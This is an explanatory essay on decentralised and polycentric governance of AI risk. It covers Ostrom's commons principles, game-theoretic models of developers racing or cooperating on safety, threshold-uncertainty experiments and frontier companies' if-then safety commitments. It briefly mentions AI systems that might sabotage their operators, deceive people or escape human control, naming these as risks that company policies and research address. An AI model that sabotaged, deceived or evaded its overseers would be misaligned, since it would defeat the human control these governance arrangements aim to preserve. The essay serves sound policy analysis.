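# Decentralised governance of AI risk: how it works, what design choices matter and how it fails

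## What decentralised governance is and whom it has to coordinate

In decentralised governance, several bodies make, check and enforce rules to limit a shared risk, and none has final authority over all the others. The risks from artificial intelligence (AI) range from fraud and bad medical advice to cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over very capable systems. The bodies involved include companies, governments, auditors and the loose groups that publish AI models for anyone to use. No world body licenses AI models, so AI governance is decentralised by default. The legal scholar Urs Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, describes it as having many centres of decision with overlapping responsibilities and no single final authority. It is much less clear how well those centres can act together.

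Under centralised governance, by contrast, one body can overrule everyone else, as when a town council sets the parking rules for every street. The arrangement remains centralised if the council hands some of its powers to neighbourhood offices but can take them back at will. Two countries on the same river have a decentralised arrangement if each sets its own limits on what factories may discharge and neither can overrule the other.

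Polycentric governance is a form of decentralised governance in which the centres are formally independent but take account of one another through shared rules, competition or dispute settlement. The two countries move towards it when they set up a joint commission to measure the water and hear complaints. Usage varies a little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working across several organisations, uses "federated" for governance under a common framework that binds every participant, and "polycentric" for governance that emerges from the participants' own choices.

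In rule-based coordination, actors agree in advance what each will do when a stated condition arises. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices reach a preset level so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. Both a central authority and a group of equals can use such rules.

### Who controls what

The actors whose choices shape AI risk each control a different part of it. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. Open-source groups here include those that publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run or alter.

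| Actor | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Which models to train, how to test them, when to release or stop | Any hold over rivals |
| Chip designers and makers | Who gets advanced hardware, and how much | A clear view of what buyers do with it |
| Cloud providers | Access to rented computing for training and running models | Full knowledge of customers' work |
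| Auditors and evaluators | An outside judgement of a system's dangers | Usually, the power to stop anything |
| Investors | Money, and the terms attached to it | Technical knowledge of the risk |
| Governments | Law, public purchasing and penalties | Reach beyond their borders |
| Open-source groups | What they publish, adapt and host | A way to recall a model once others have copied it |
| Deploying firms and users | Where a system goes to work and how far people rely on it | Knowledge of flaws built in earlier |

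Rosenbacke and colleagues attribute the difficulty to different actors holding the abilities to build, check and stop AI, with no structure connecting them. A company can slow its own work but not a competitor's, and an outside evaluator can inspect AI systems and warn about them.

The AI supply chain involves thousands of organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces who supplies, funds, owns, regulates or competes with whom, starting from 36 developers of large general-purpose models. The researchers used a language model to extract these ties from public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers filtered out those that rarely appeared. The map is densest around the big developers, where the search began, and it omits private deals. It shows that one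 organisation often plays several roles. A cloud provider may also train models and sell applications, which could make it reluctant to enforce rules against a customer whose success it shares.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act already divides duties along these lines, between providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on them, and deployers who use those systems. Model providers generally have more expertise and money, while system providers and deployers know more about the setting in which a system is used. But *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that spreading development over many organisations blurs responsibility, and that a flaw in one updated model can pass to many downstream products when the organisations communicate badly.

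### From city government to the commons

The theory of polycentric governance began with an argument about American cities. Reformers complained that metropolitan regions had no single government. Federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts (bodies with a single job, such as water supply) each governed a part. The reformers called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge the pieces. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) nicknamed the single-centre ideal "Gargantua" and proposed that the many centres might work as a system. They argued that formally independent centres may or may not behave independently in practice. If cities compete, sign contracts with one another and settle disputes in common courts, they can come to act in coherent and predictable ways, though only observation can show whether they do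 in a given region.

The Ostrom of that article was Vincent Ostrom. His wife and collaborator, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, did much of the empirical research. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere, and found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But efficiency also rose where only a few producers supplied radio communication and crime laboratories, so the right scale depended on the task.

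Elinor Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies her ideas to AI, defines these as resources where keeping users out is costly and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders sharing an open pasture would ruin it, and many scholars concluded that only private ownership or government control could save such a resource. The field evidence was more mixed. In a comparison of 47 irrigation systems, 18 of the 25 run by farmers performed well, a larger share than among those run by government agencies. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where, and 11 had no organisation. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) therefore rejected the prediction that users would always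 ruin a shared resource, while granting that some communities do let their forests and fisheries decline.

She had hoped to identify the rules that worked, but the rules associated with success varied from place to place. The case studies contained 27 kinds of rule about who could take part and 112 about where, when and how people could harvest. So in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she instead set out eight more general "design principles", features that long-lived institutions tended to share and failed ones tended to lack.

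*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) later examined 91 studies relevant to the principles and coded 77 separate cases. It split three of the principles in two. In the table, a case counts "for" a principle if the commons succeeded with the feature present or failed with it absent, and "against" if the commons succeeded with the feature absent or failed with it present. The totals differ because many cases lacked information on some features.

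| Principle | What it does in a working commons | Cases for / against |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear boundaries: users | Members know who may draw on the resource; fishing villages limit the catch mainly by keeping outsiders away | 53 / 10 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries: resource | Everyone knows which water, woods or pasture the rules cover | 29 / 13 |
| 2a. Fit with local conditions | Rules follow the state of the resource; Peruvian irrigators share water by the needs of their fields, but in a drought secure a minimum for every household | 25 / 5 |
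| 2b. Benefits in proportion to costs | In one Andean system, farmers owe maintenance work according to the land they irrigate, which they regard as fair | 20 / 2 |
| 3. A say in the rules | People who live under a rule can change it when it stops working | 36 / 13 |
| 4a. Monitoring | Someone checks the resource and its users, so a cheat cannot count on secrecy | 50 / 13 |
| 4b. Accountable monitors | The checkers are users themselves or answer to them | 35 / 3 |
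| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with the gravity or repetition of the offence, which deters without splitting the group | 25 / 11 |
| 6. Cheap dispute settlement | A quick local hearing keeps a quarrel from ending cooperation | 32 / 10 |
| 7. Recognition from outside | Government leaves users free to make their own rules | 35 / 16 |
| 8. Nested layers | Small groups run their branch canals and a larger body runs the main one | 34 / 17 |

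Every principle has at least twice as many cases supporting it as contradicting it. The association with success is weakest for nested layers, the principle closest to polycentricity, and 13 of the 20 failures with information on nesting had nested layers too. Of the 42 commons that had monitors, 32 succeeded; of the 28 whose monitors were users or answered to users, 27 succeeded. In the Nepalese forest of Jylachitti, each household contributed to the guards' pay and users supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, also in Nepal, local authorities paid the guards, users had no such role, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

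These are associations across published cases, and the condition of a commons can affect how people govern it. One study of 95 Indian forests found that forests were in worse condition where villages had guards, probably because villagers hire guards once a forest is already in poor condition. Cox and colleagues examined only community-managed commons and remained unsure whether the principles hold at other scales.

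### How far the comparison with AI holds

Paul Stern's *Design principles for global commons* (2011) lists what the local cases have in common. The resource covers a limited area. Its users number from tens to a few thousand, take from it deliberately, are themselves harmed by overuse and share a culture. The resource also recovers fast enough for them to learn from mistakes. AI development fits this description in some respects but fits it poorly in others.

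AI looks easier to coordinate than a fishery in terms of the number of parties involved. Only a few companies train frontier models, the whole industry knows who they are, and they deal with one another again with each generation of models, all of which favours bargaining and reputation. But the group stays small only while these companies keep control of their models. Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can restrict its use to a defined group.

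Irrigators can see a neighbour's open sluice gate, but AI developers can't easily see each other's training methods, test results and near-accidents, because this information is kept on private computers and developers have commercial reasons to keep it there. In laboratory experiments on shared resources, isolated and anonymous players took too much, and letting them talk reduced the damage. AI companies can talk to each other too, but they have far more trouble than irrigators in checking what they hear.

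AI developers also release new models within months, so a rule that suited one model may miss the dangers of the next. Farmers can take years to revise their rules because water behaves roughly the same from one decade to the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish the time they take to build a model alongside the time they take to check it.

Cox and colleagues report an argument by the political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor that the successful commons worked because their members were mutually vulnerable, and that this explains why they could satisfy the design principles at all. A farmer who wrecks a shared canal loses water along with everyone else. An AI developer keeps much of the gain from moving quickly, while most victims of an accident may be strangers. Its managers would not escape a global catastrophe, so they share some interest in preventing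 one, but that interest restrains them only as far as they believe in the danger.

The most serious difference between a village commons and AI is how much harm a single breach can do. A village can absorb the loss when someone takes water out of turn, and graduated sanctions, which start with a light fine, depend on this. Angle Journal's *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) separates technological risks that call for almost everyone's effort, such as climate change, from "wildfire" risks, where a single person or group can harm everyone. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a mild first penalty would come too late, and there might be little chance to improve the rules afterwards. Many AI harms are not of this kind. A biased hiring tool injures a limited number of people and regulators can correct it, so the lessons of the commons apply to it fairly well. They apply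 least well to the catastrophic risks that prompt most calls for coordination among frontier developers.

Defenders of the polycentric approach reply that its theorists never confined it to villages. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that many local and global problems are similar in substance and underlying logic, and that a global regime which undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. Ostrom Workshop's *A Few Key Examples*, a reading list from the Ostroms' research centre at Indiana University, includes Elinor Ostrom's 2010 article on polycentric systems and global environmental change. Stern adapted the principles to both global resources and the risks of emerging technologies. He dropped the requirement for clear boundaries, which he considered meaningless at that scale. Ostrom wanted monitors to answer to the users, but Stern wanted them to be accountable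 to everyone affected and independent of the major users, who have an incentive to under-report. He also added principles, including investment in science and planning for institutional change.

This reply answers the objection about scale, at least in theory, but few successes support it. Stern himself notes that global commons lack the many successful cases from which Ostrom derived her list. Elinor Ostrom (2008), in *The Challenge of Common-Pool Resources*, acknowledged two decades of failure to halt ocean overfishing and major deforestation. The climate example also does not address the wildfire problem, because one country that ignores its emissions target makes the climate slightly worse and the others still have time to respond.

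### The case for many centres and what it assumes

The usual argument for decentralisation starts from local knowledge. Fishers notice a change in the stock before a distant ministry does, and a hospital knows how its doctors use a diagnostic program. This knowledge helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the reverse situation, in which users know best how they will rely on a system but may not know about failures that others found earlier in the supply chain.

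Separate centres can also try different rules and copy what works. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls this adaptation through diversity and expects it to come from overlapping authorities. The centres can learn from these experiments only if they publish comparable results, including unfavourable ones, and keep each experiment small enough that the other centres would survive its failure.

Resilience is the third attraction. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) recommends spreading oversight across model design, technical evaluation, deploying institutions, law and public criticism, so that safety does not depend on one fragile layer. Adding a centre lowers the risk when any one centre can block a release, but raises it when any one can go ahead alone. Suppose a dangerous model must pass three independent checks before release, and each check misses the danger one time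 in five. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose ten developers each decide alone, each with an independent 2% chance of releasing something catastrophic. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

The first calculation also holds only if the checks fail for different reasons. Three auditors who all work from the test results a developer chose to show them are not much better than one. Suppliers can create the same problem. Cen and colleagues warn of chokepoints, where a few firms control the supply of an input such as chips or computing, and a local failure can spread through organisations that look independent.

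## Why independent actors supply too little safety

When an AI developer spends three months testing a model before release, it bears the cost alone, while the public and even its rivals share the benefit of lower risk. That makes lower risk what economists call a public good, something people can benefit from without paying for it. Public goods invite free-riding, where actors benefit from others' restraint or spending without contributing their own. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that this applies to preparing for AI accidents, because companies that slow down, narrow a model's uses or keep emergency capacity on standby bear the cost while everyone else shares the benefit. Mengesha adds that companies prefer to keep their plans vague, since a written trigger for action would leave them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

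Cooperation can also fail without free-riding. Developers who would all prefer to be careful may still rush because they do not trust one another. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, distinguishes this lack of trust from free-riding.

### Two games with different remedies

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The table gives invented payoffs for two versions of this situation, with A's payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

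| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A careful, B rushes | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A rushes, B careful | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both rush | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by rushing whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful; if B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. B reasons in the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Promises do not help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still gains by rushing, so the payoffs have to change. If a regulator fined each developer 2 points for rushing, a developer that rushed would get 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a rushing one, and being careful would be the better choice in both cases. Companies that meet repeatedly can impose a similar penalty themselves by punishing a cheat later.

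The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Here A prefers to be careful if B is careful (4 against 3) and to rush if B rushes (2 against 1). Both being careful and both rushing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Each would prefer that both be careful but fears being the only careful one. With these payoffs, A should be careful if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to be careful. The developers therefore need confidence in each other more than they need fines, and that confidence might come from talking, inspection or a pledge that binds each side only if the other signs.

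In a larger group, it is harder to be confident that everyone else will be careful. Suppose A has nine rivals, and the result will be spoiled if even one of them rushes. To be 50% sure that all nine will be careful, A must be about 93% sure of each one, because 0.926⁹ is about 0.5.

AI developers' incentives to cooperate on safety depend largely on how much of the harm from an accident they expect to suffer themselves. A developer that expects strangers to bear nearly all of it is close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which it gains by cutting corners whatever its rivals do. A developer that believes a rushed model could ruin its own business or kill its own staff may prefer to be careful as long as its rivals are. Anyone designing an agreement therefore has to ask whether the members would cheat even if they trusted one another, because better communication would not stop them in that case.

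### How separate efforts combine

Incentives also depend on how separate efforts combine to produce a level of protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* compares three rules. Under summation, contributions are added together, so one actor can make up for another. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everybody, while under the best-shot rule the largest contribution sets it.

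AI safety includes all three kinds of good. Each company that screens its users reduces AI-assisted fraud a little, so protection against fraud is roughly the sum of the companies' efforts. A published method for detecting deception by AI models would be a best-shot good, since one laboratory's success would serve everyone. Protection against models that could help someone build a biological weapon is closer to a weakest-link good, because an attacker will look for the developer with the poorest safeguards.

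If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, as in the earlier example, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If one of them is careless and has a 20% chance instead, the joint probability falls to 0.98⁹ × 0.80, or about 0.67. The other nine could raise it only to 0.80, even by eliminating their own risk completely, whereas bringing the careless developer up to their standard would restore it to 0.82. This is a softened version of the weakest-link rule, in which everyone's care still counts but the worst performer limits how high the joint probability can go.

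An agreement's designers need to know whose effort matters before they ask members for more. It makes sense for careful companies to give their safety tools to careless ones when the risk is a weakest-link one, but for a best-shot problem it may be better for everyone to pay one or two capable teams.

Theory predicts that players free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed this. A player who shirks in a weakest-link game reduces its own protection as well as everyone else's, while each player in a best-shot game can wait for somebody else to succeed. The weakest-link result is encouraging for catastrophic AI risks only if the careless developer realises that it is the weakest link and expects to suffer from the failure.

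### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' systems are never used, so the risk depends only on the winner's level of safety.

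A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to its risk, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so every team chooses that level. If µ is at least as large as en, they all choose total safety.

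Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table applies their formulas with µ set to 2, so the largest possible capability gap is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
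|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more enmity never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

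The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Private knowledge can be riskier still. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when everyone knows both.

This matters for calls for transparency because the dangerous information in the model is about capability. The model does not cover what would happen if teams could inspect one another's precautions. The designers of an agreement would have to decide which facts to share and with whom. For example, companies could show an auditor their safety tests and accident records while keeping their progress towards the next model confidential. Armstrong and colleagues warn, however, that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements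 need.

The model has one finish line, whereas real companies release a succession of AI systems, lose customers after failures and can tighten their precautions between releases. It also assumes that precautions make a disaster less likely after a team wins but never help it win. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objects that systems may need some safety to be effective in the real world. These simplifications probably make the model too pessimistic. However, it also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, while in practice thieves could steal a dangerous system from the company in third place. The percentages show the direction of each factor's effect under these assumptions and are not forecasts.

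Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, and encouraging teams to merge so that there are fewer of them. But mergers remove some of the independent judgement that is one of the attractions of having many centres, and the model does not include this drawback.

Evolutionary models assume that developers copy strategies that have worked well for others, rather than calculating an equilibrium. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) applies this method to a race in which unsafe developers advance faster but may suffer a setback. When a company could achieve supremacy quickly, developers that ignored safety tended to win and society was worse off, which suggests a need for regulation. But private and public interests conflicted only under some combinations of risk and timing. In slower races, there were conditions in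 which society did better if developers took more risks, so enforcing safety rules would do harm. A regulator would therefore need to estimate both how long the race will last and how dangerous it is to skip safety measures, and both estimates are disputed for AI.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

The race model assumes that developers know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, but nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Economists have studied a similar uncertainty in laboratory games about climate tipping points, beyond which damage becomes sudden and severe.

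Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, divided 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only a range centred on 150, from which a computer drew the exact number at the end. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

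| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | None | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | None | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | None for certain; one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

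Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted this sharp break. If a group is on course to contribute enough chips to be completely safe, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses the €0.05 it would have returned, a net gain of €0.95. Holding it back also raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. If the range is 10 chips wide, the expected loss is €1.50 and the player should contribute, but if it is 20 wide, the expected loss is only €0.75 and the player should hold back. The gain and the expected loss are equal at a width of about 15.8 chips. Below that width the players are in something like a stag hunt, where each will contribute if the others do, and above it they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

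Uncertainty about how bad the damage would be is less of a problem. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same two economists, found that cooperation survived this uncertainty. Mengesha, who applies this research to frontier AI, writes that uncertainty about either the location or the consequences of a threshold makes cooperation collapse, but the 2012 result supports only the claim about location.

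A similar game run later in Vienna suggests that the collapse isn't inevitable even then (Carlsson, Ek and Lange 2024, *One bad apple spoils the barrel*). When success depended on the group's total contributions, 60% of groups reached a known threshold, and groups facing a range of 100 to 200 had an average success probability of 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Vienna players mostly kept their pledges and had no practice rounds in which to see others contribute too little. Their expensive tokens also cost only €0.50. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, this lower price moves the dividing line from about 16 to about 33. That may help to explain why groups still cooperated with a range of 140 to 160, but it cannot explain the result for the range of 100 to 200.

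Carlsson and colleagues did find that success collapsed under the weakest-link rule, where every member had to reach the threshold individually. It fell from 90% when players knew they needed 15 tokens each to 15% when the requirement could be anything from 10 to 20. Average contributions hardly changed, but 5% of players contributed nothing, and one such player was enough to make a group of ten fail. Harrison and Hirshleifer's finding that free-riding is least common in weakest-link games is therefore only partly reassuring.

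Communication helped even though players' promises were not binding. When players knew the weakest-link threshold, 30% of groups succeeded before they could exchange pledges and proposals, and 90% succeeded afterwards. When the threshold was uncertain, communication raised the average chance of success only from 2% to 15%, so it could not replace knowing where the threshold was.

Actors might learn where a threshold lies only after cooperation has begun to fail. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this possibility with 240 people, who played a ten-round game in groups of six. The threshold was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold received a warning that narrowed the range. Those that received no warning contributed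 an average of $101. Groups given a range of $84–156 contributed $109, which was not a reliable improvement, while groups given a range of $108–132 contributed $124. If the threshold had been $120, 30% of the groups without a warning and 70% of those with the more precise warning would have reached it. There were only ten groups of each kind, so even that gap could be due to chance.

AI developers know less than any of these students did. The students knew that a threshold existed and how likely each possible value was, whereas AI experts disagree about where the dangerous level of capability lies and whether there is a single level. The students also spent small sums supplied by the researchers, while a company that holds back a model may lose customers and investors.

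One response is to agree on an artificial line, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge above which every company must add specified safeguards. Everyone can see where such a line is, so it could coordinate expectations as the known threshold of 150 chips did. But crossing it causes no automatic loss, so a company may decide that a small breach is harmless. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter people, the parties need to create their own penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. The designers of an AI agreement would have to decide what members will do when someone crosses the line.

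### Five conditions for a coordination failure

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper published in December of that year, argues that AI development is a coordination failure of an especially stubborn kind. According to Dasdan, such failures occur when five conditions hold:

1. Several actors decide independently, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
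3. Each does better by seeking an advantage, whatever the others do.
4. All would be better off if everyone showed restraint than if nobody did.
5. Barriers such as hidden cheating or the lack of a central authority prevent enforcement.

The first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and the fifth adds that nobody can easily change its payoffs. Dasdan proves that these conditions produce a lasting failure, but much of the proof follows directly from the definitions. If rushing is always better for each developer, every developer will rush. The list is more useful for checking which condition a proposed remedy would remove. For AI, Dasdan considers governing computing power perhaps the most promising approach, because it would make some verification possible.

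The claim that all five conditions are necessary is too strong. A large developer might rush whatever its small rival does, while the small one would be careful if the large one were. The third condition does not hold for the small developer, yet the only equilibrium is still for both to rush. A rule that made the large developer careful would make the small one careful too. Bank runs, one of Dasdan's own examples, do not fit the third condition either. Depositors withdraw their money because they fear that others will, and would leave it in the bank if they expected everyone else to. This is a stag hunt, and deposit insurance works largely by giving depositors the confidence to stay.

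Dasdan also tries to measure how hard different problems are to coordinate. He rates each condition as low, medium, high or extreme, converts the ratings into 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and takes their geometric mean. Transformative AI scores 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs score 1,000 each. The difference is a factor of four, not the orders of magnitude Dasdan describes, and even that depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If each step up the ratings doubled the number instead of multiplying it by ten, AI would score only about 1.5 times as high as climate change.

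The weakest part of the argument is its account of what AI developers want. Dasdan argues that rushing is always the better choice for a developer, because the first company to reach advanced AI may capture the whole market and a company that holds back while others advance will become obsolete. Dasdan also argues that all developers would prefer mutual restraint, because a rushed system is so likely to be unsafe that even the winner should expect to lose. These arguments conflict. If winning by rushing brings an expected loss, a developer whose rivals hold back does better by holding back too, and the third condition fails.

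Dasdan acknowledges that developers may discount extreme risks. This would help explain why they are tempted to rush, but it would also mean that the only benefits they see in mutual restraint are avoiding duplicated research and wasteful spending. Whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt therefore depends partly on what their leaders believe, and the answer may differ from one company to the next.

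## Risk thresholds and if-then commitments as common rules

Several AI companies have already set risk thresholds for their own models through if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. The company decides what to do before it is under pressure, as a stock exchange does when it sets rules for halting trading in advance. Whether these commitments also coordinate the companies depends on how similar the commitments are and on what each company does when a competitor ignores the danger.

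### From a named harm to a decision

The company first names a harm and works out how a model could contribute to it. For example, an unskilled criminal might use a model to shut down a power station. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the commitment takes effect. In this example, the threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended control system without expert help.

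Staff or outside specialists then test whether they can get the model to do the dangerous thing in a controlled setting. They have to try hard, because a determined attacker may succeed where a weak test did not. If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards it promised, such as blocking certain requests, restricting who may use the model or guarding its weights against theft. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release or, for the most serious dangers, halts development.

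Somebody also has to judge whether the test results mean the threshold has been crossed and whether the safeguards are good enough. The rule should name that person in advance, since the answer may cost the company a lot of money.

### Three companies' rules on cyberattacks

Anthropic (the developer of Claude), OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind were early to publish detailed policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. The table compares how the three companies treat a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and, for Google DeepMind, the 2025 update of METR's report.

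| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | Two levels, High and Critical | None | Yes, among its "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Where the line lies | Critical: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal | Not defined | The smallest set of abilities a model needs to open a foreseeable path to severe harm |
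| What follows | High: safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans | No duty specific to cyberattacks | Protection of model weights, limits on deployment, and conditions for halting release or development |

Anthropic's table of thresholds covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that might sabotage their operators, and the automation of research. Its 2024 policy mentioned cyber operations only as needing "significant investigation", according to the critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic has other rules on misuse, so the gap does not mean that it ignores cyberattacks, but it leaves competitors with no cyber threshold to match.

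OpenAI's threshold is the most detailed of the three, but people could still disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

### How separate policies became a loose common rule

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR had counted twelve published policies by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signers had not published one that METR counted.

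The policies overlap most on the least demanding elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the text, and eleven cover the protection of model weights. Only nine contain capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. The policies of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42) contain all nine elements that METR looked for. METR's comparison used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company rewrote two months later.

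Even policies that share an element can use the same word for different levels of danger. Microsoft would class a model as Critical, its top level, if it could enable someone with little skill to build a known biological weapon. OpenAI's Critical level requires more. The model must be able either to help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or to complete the whole production process without human intervention. A competitor therefore learns little from an announcement that a model is "not Critical" unless it knows whose scale the company used.

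Legislators have since given the practice some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk. METR's extracts show that the California law lets developers choose their own thresholds.

### Choices in writing the rule

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows before training roughly how much it will use. But a small, efficient model can be more dangerous than a large, wasteful one, and companies keep improving models after their main training. OpenAI uses computing power as the trigger in its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how it meets legal duties, and capabilities as the trigger in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's 2024 policy combined the two. A fourfold increase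 in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, prompted new tests, and the model's capabilities then determined the safeguards.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. The measure takes little compute and is continuous, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026),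 which relays these points from TechCrunch, adds that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Competitors would need to run the same test on the same text before they could use perplexity as a shared threshold.

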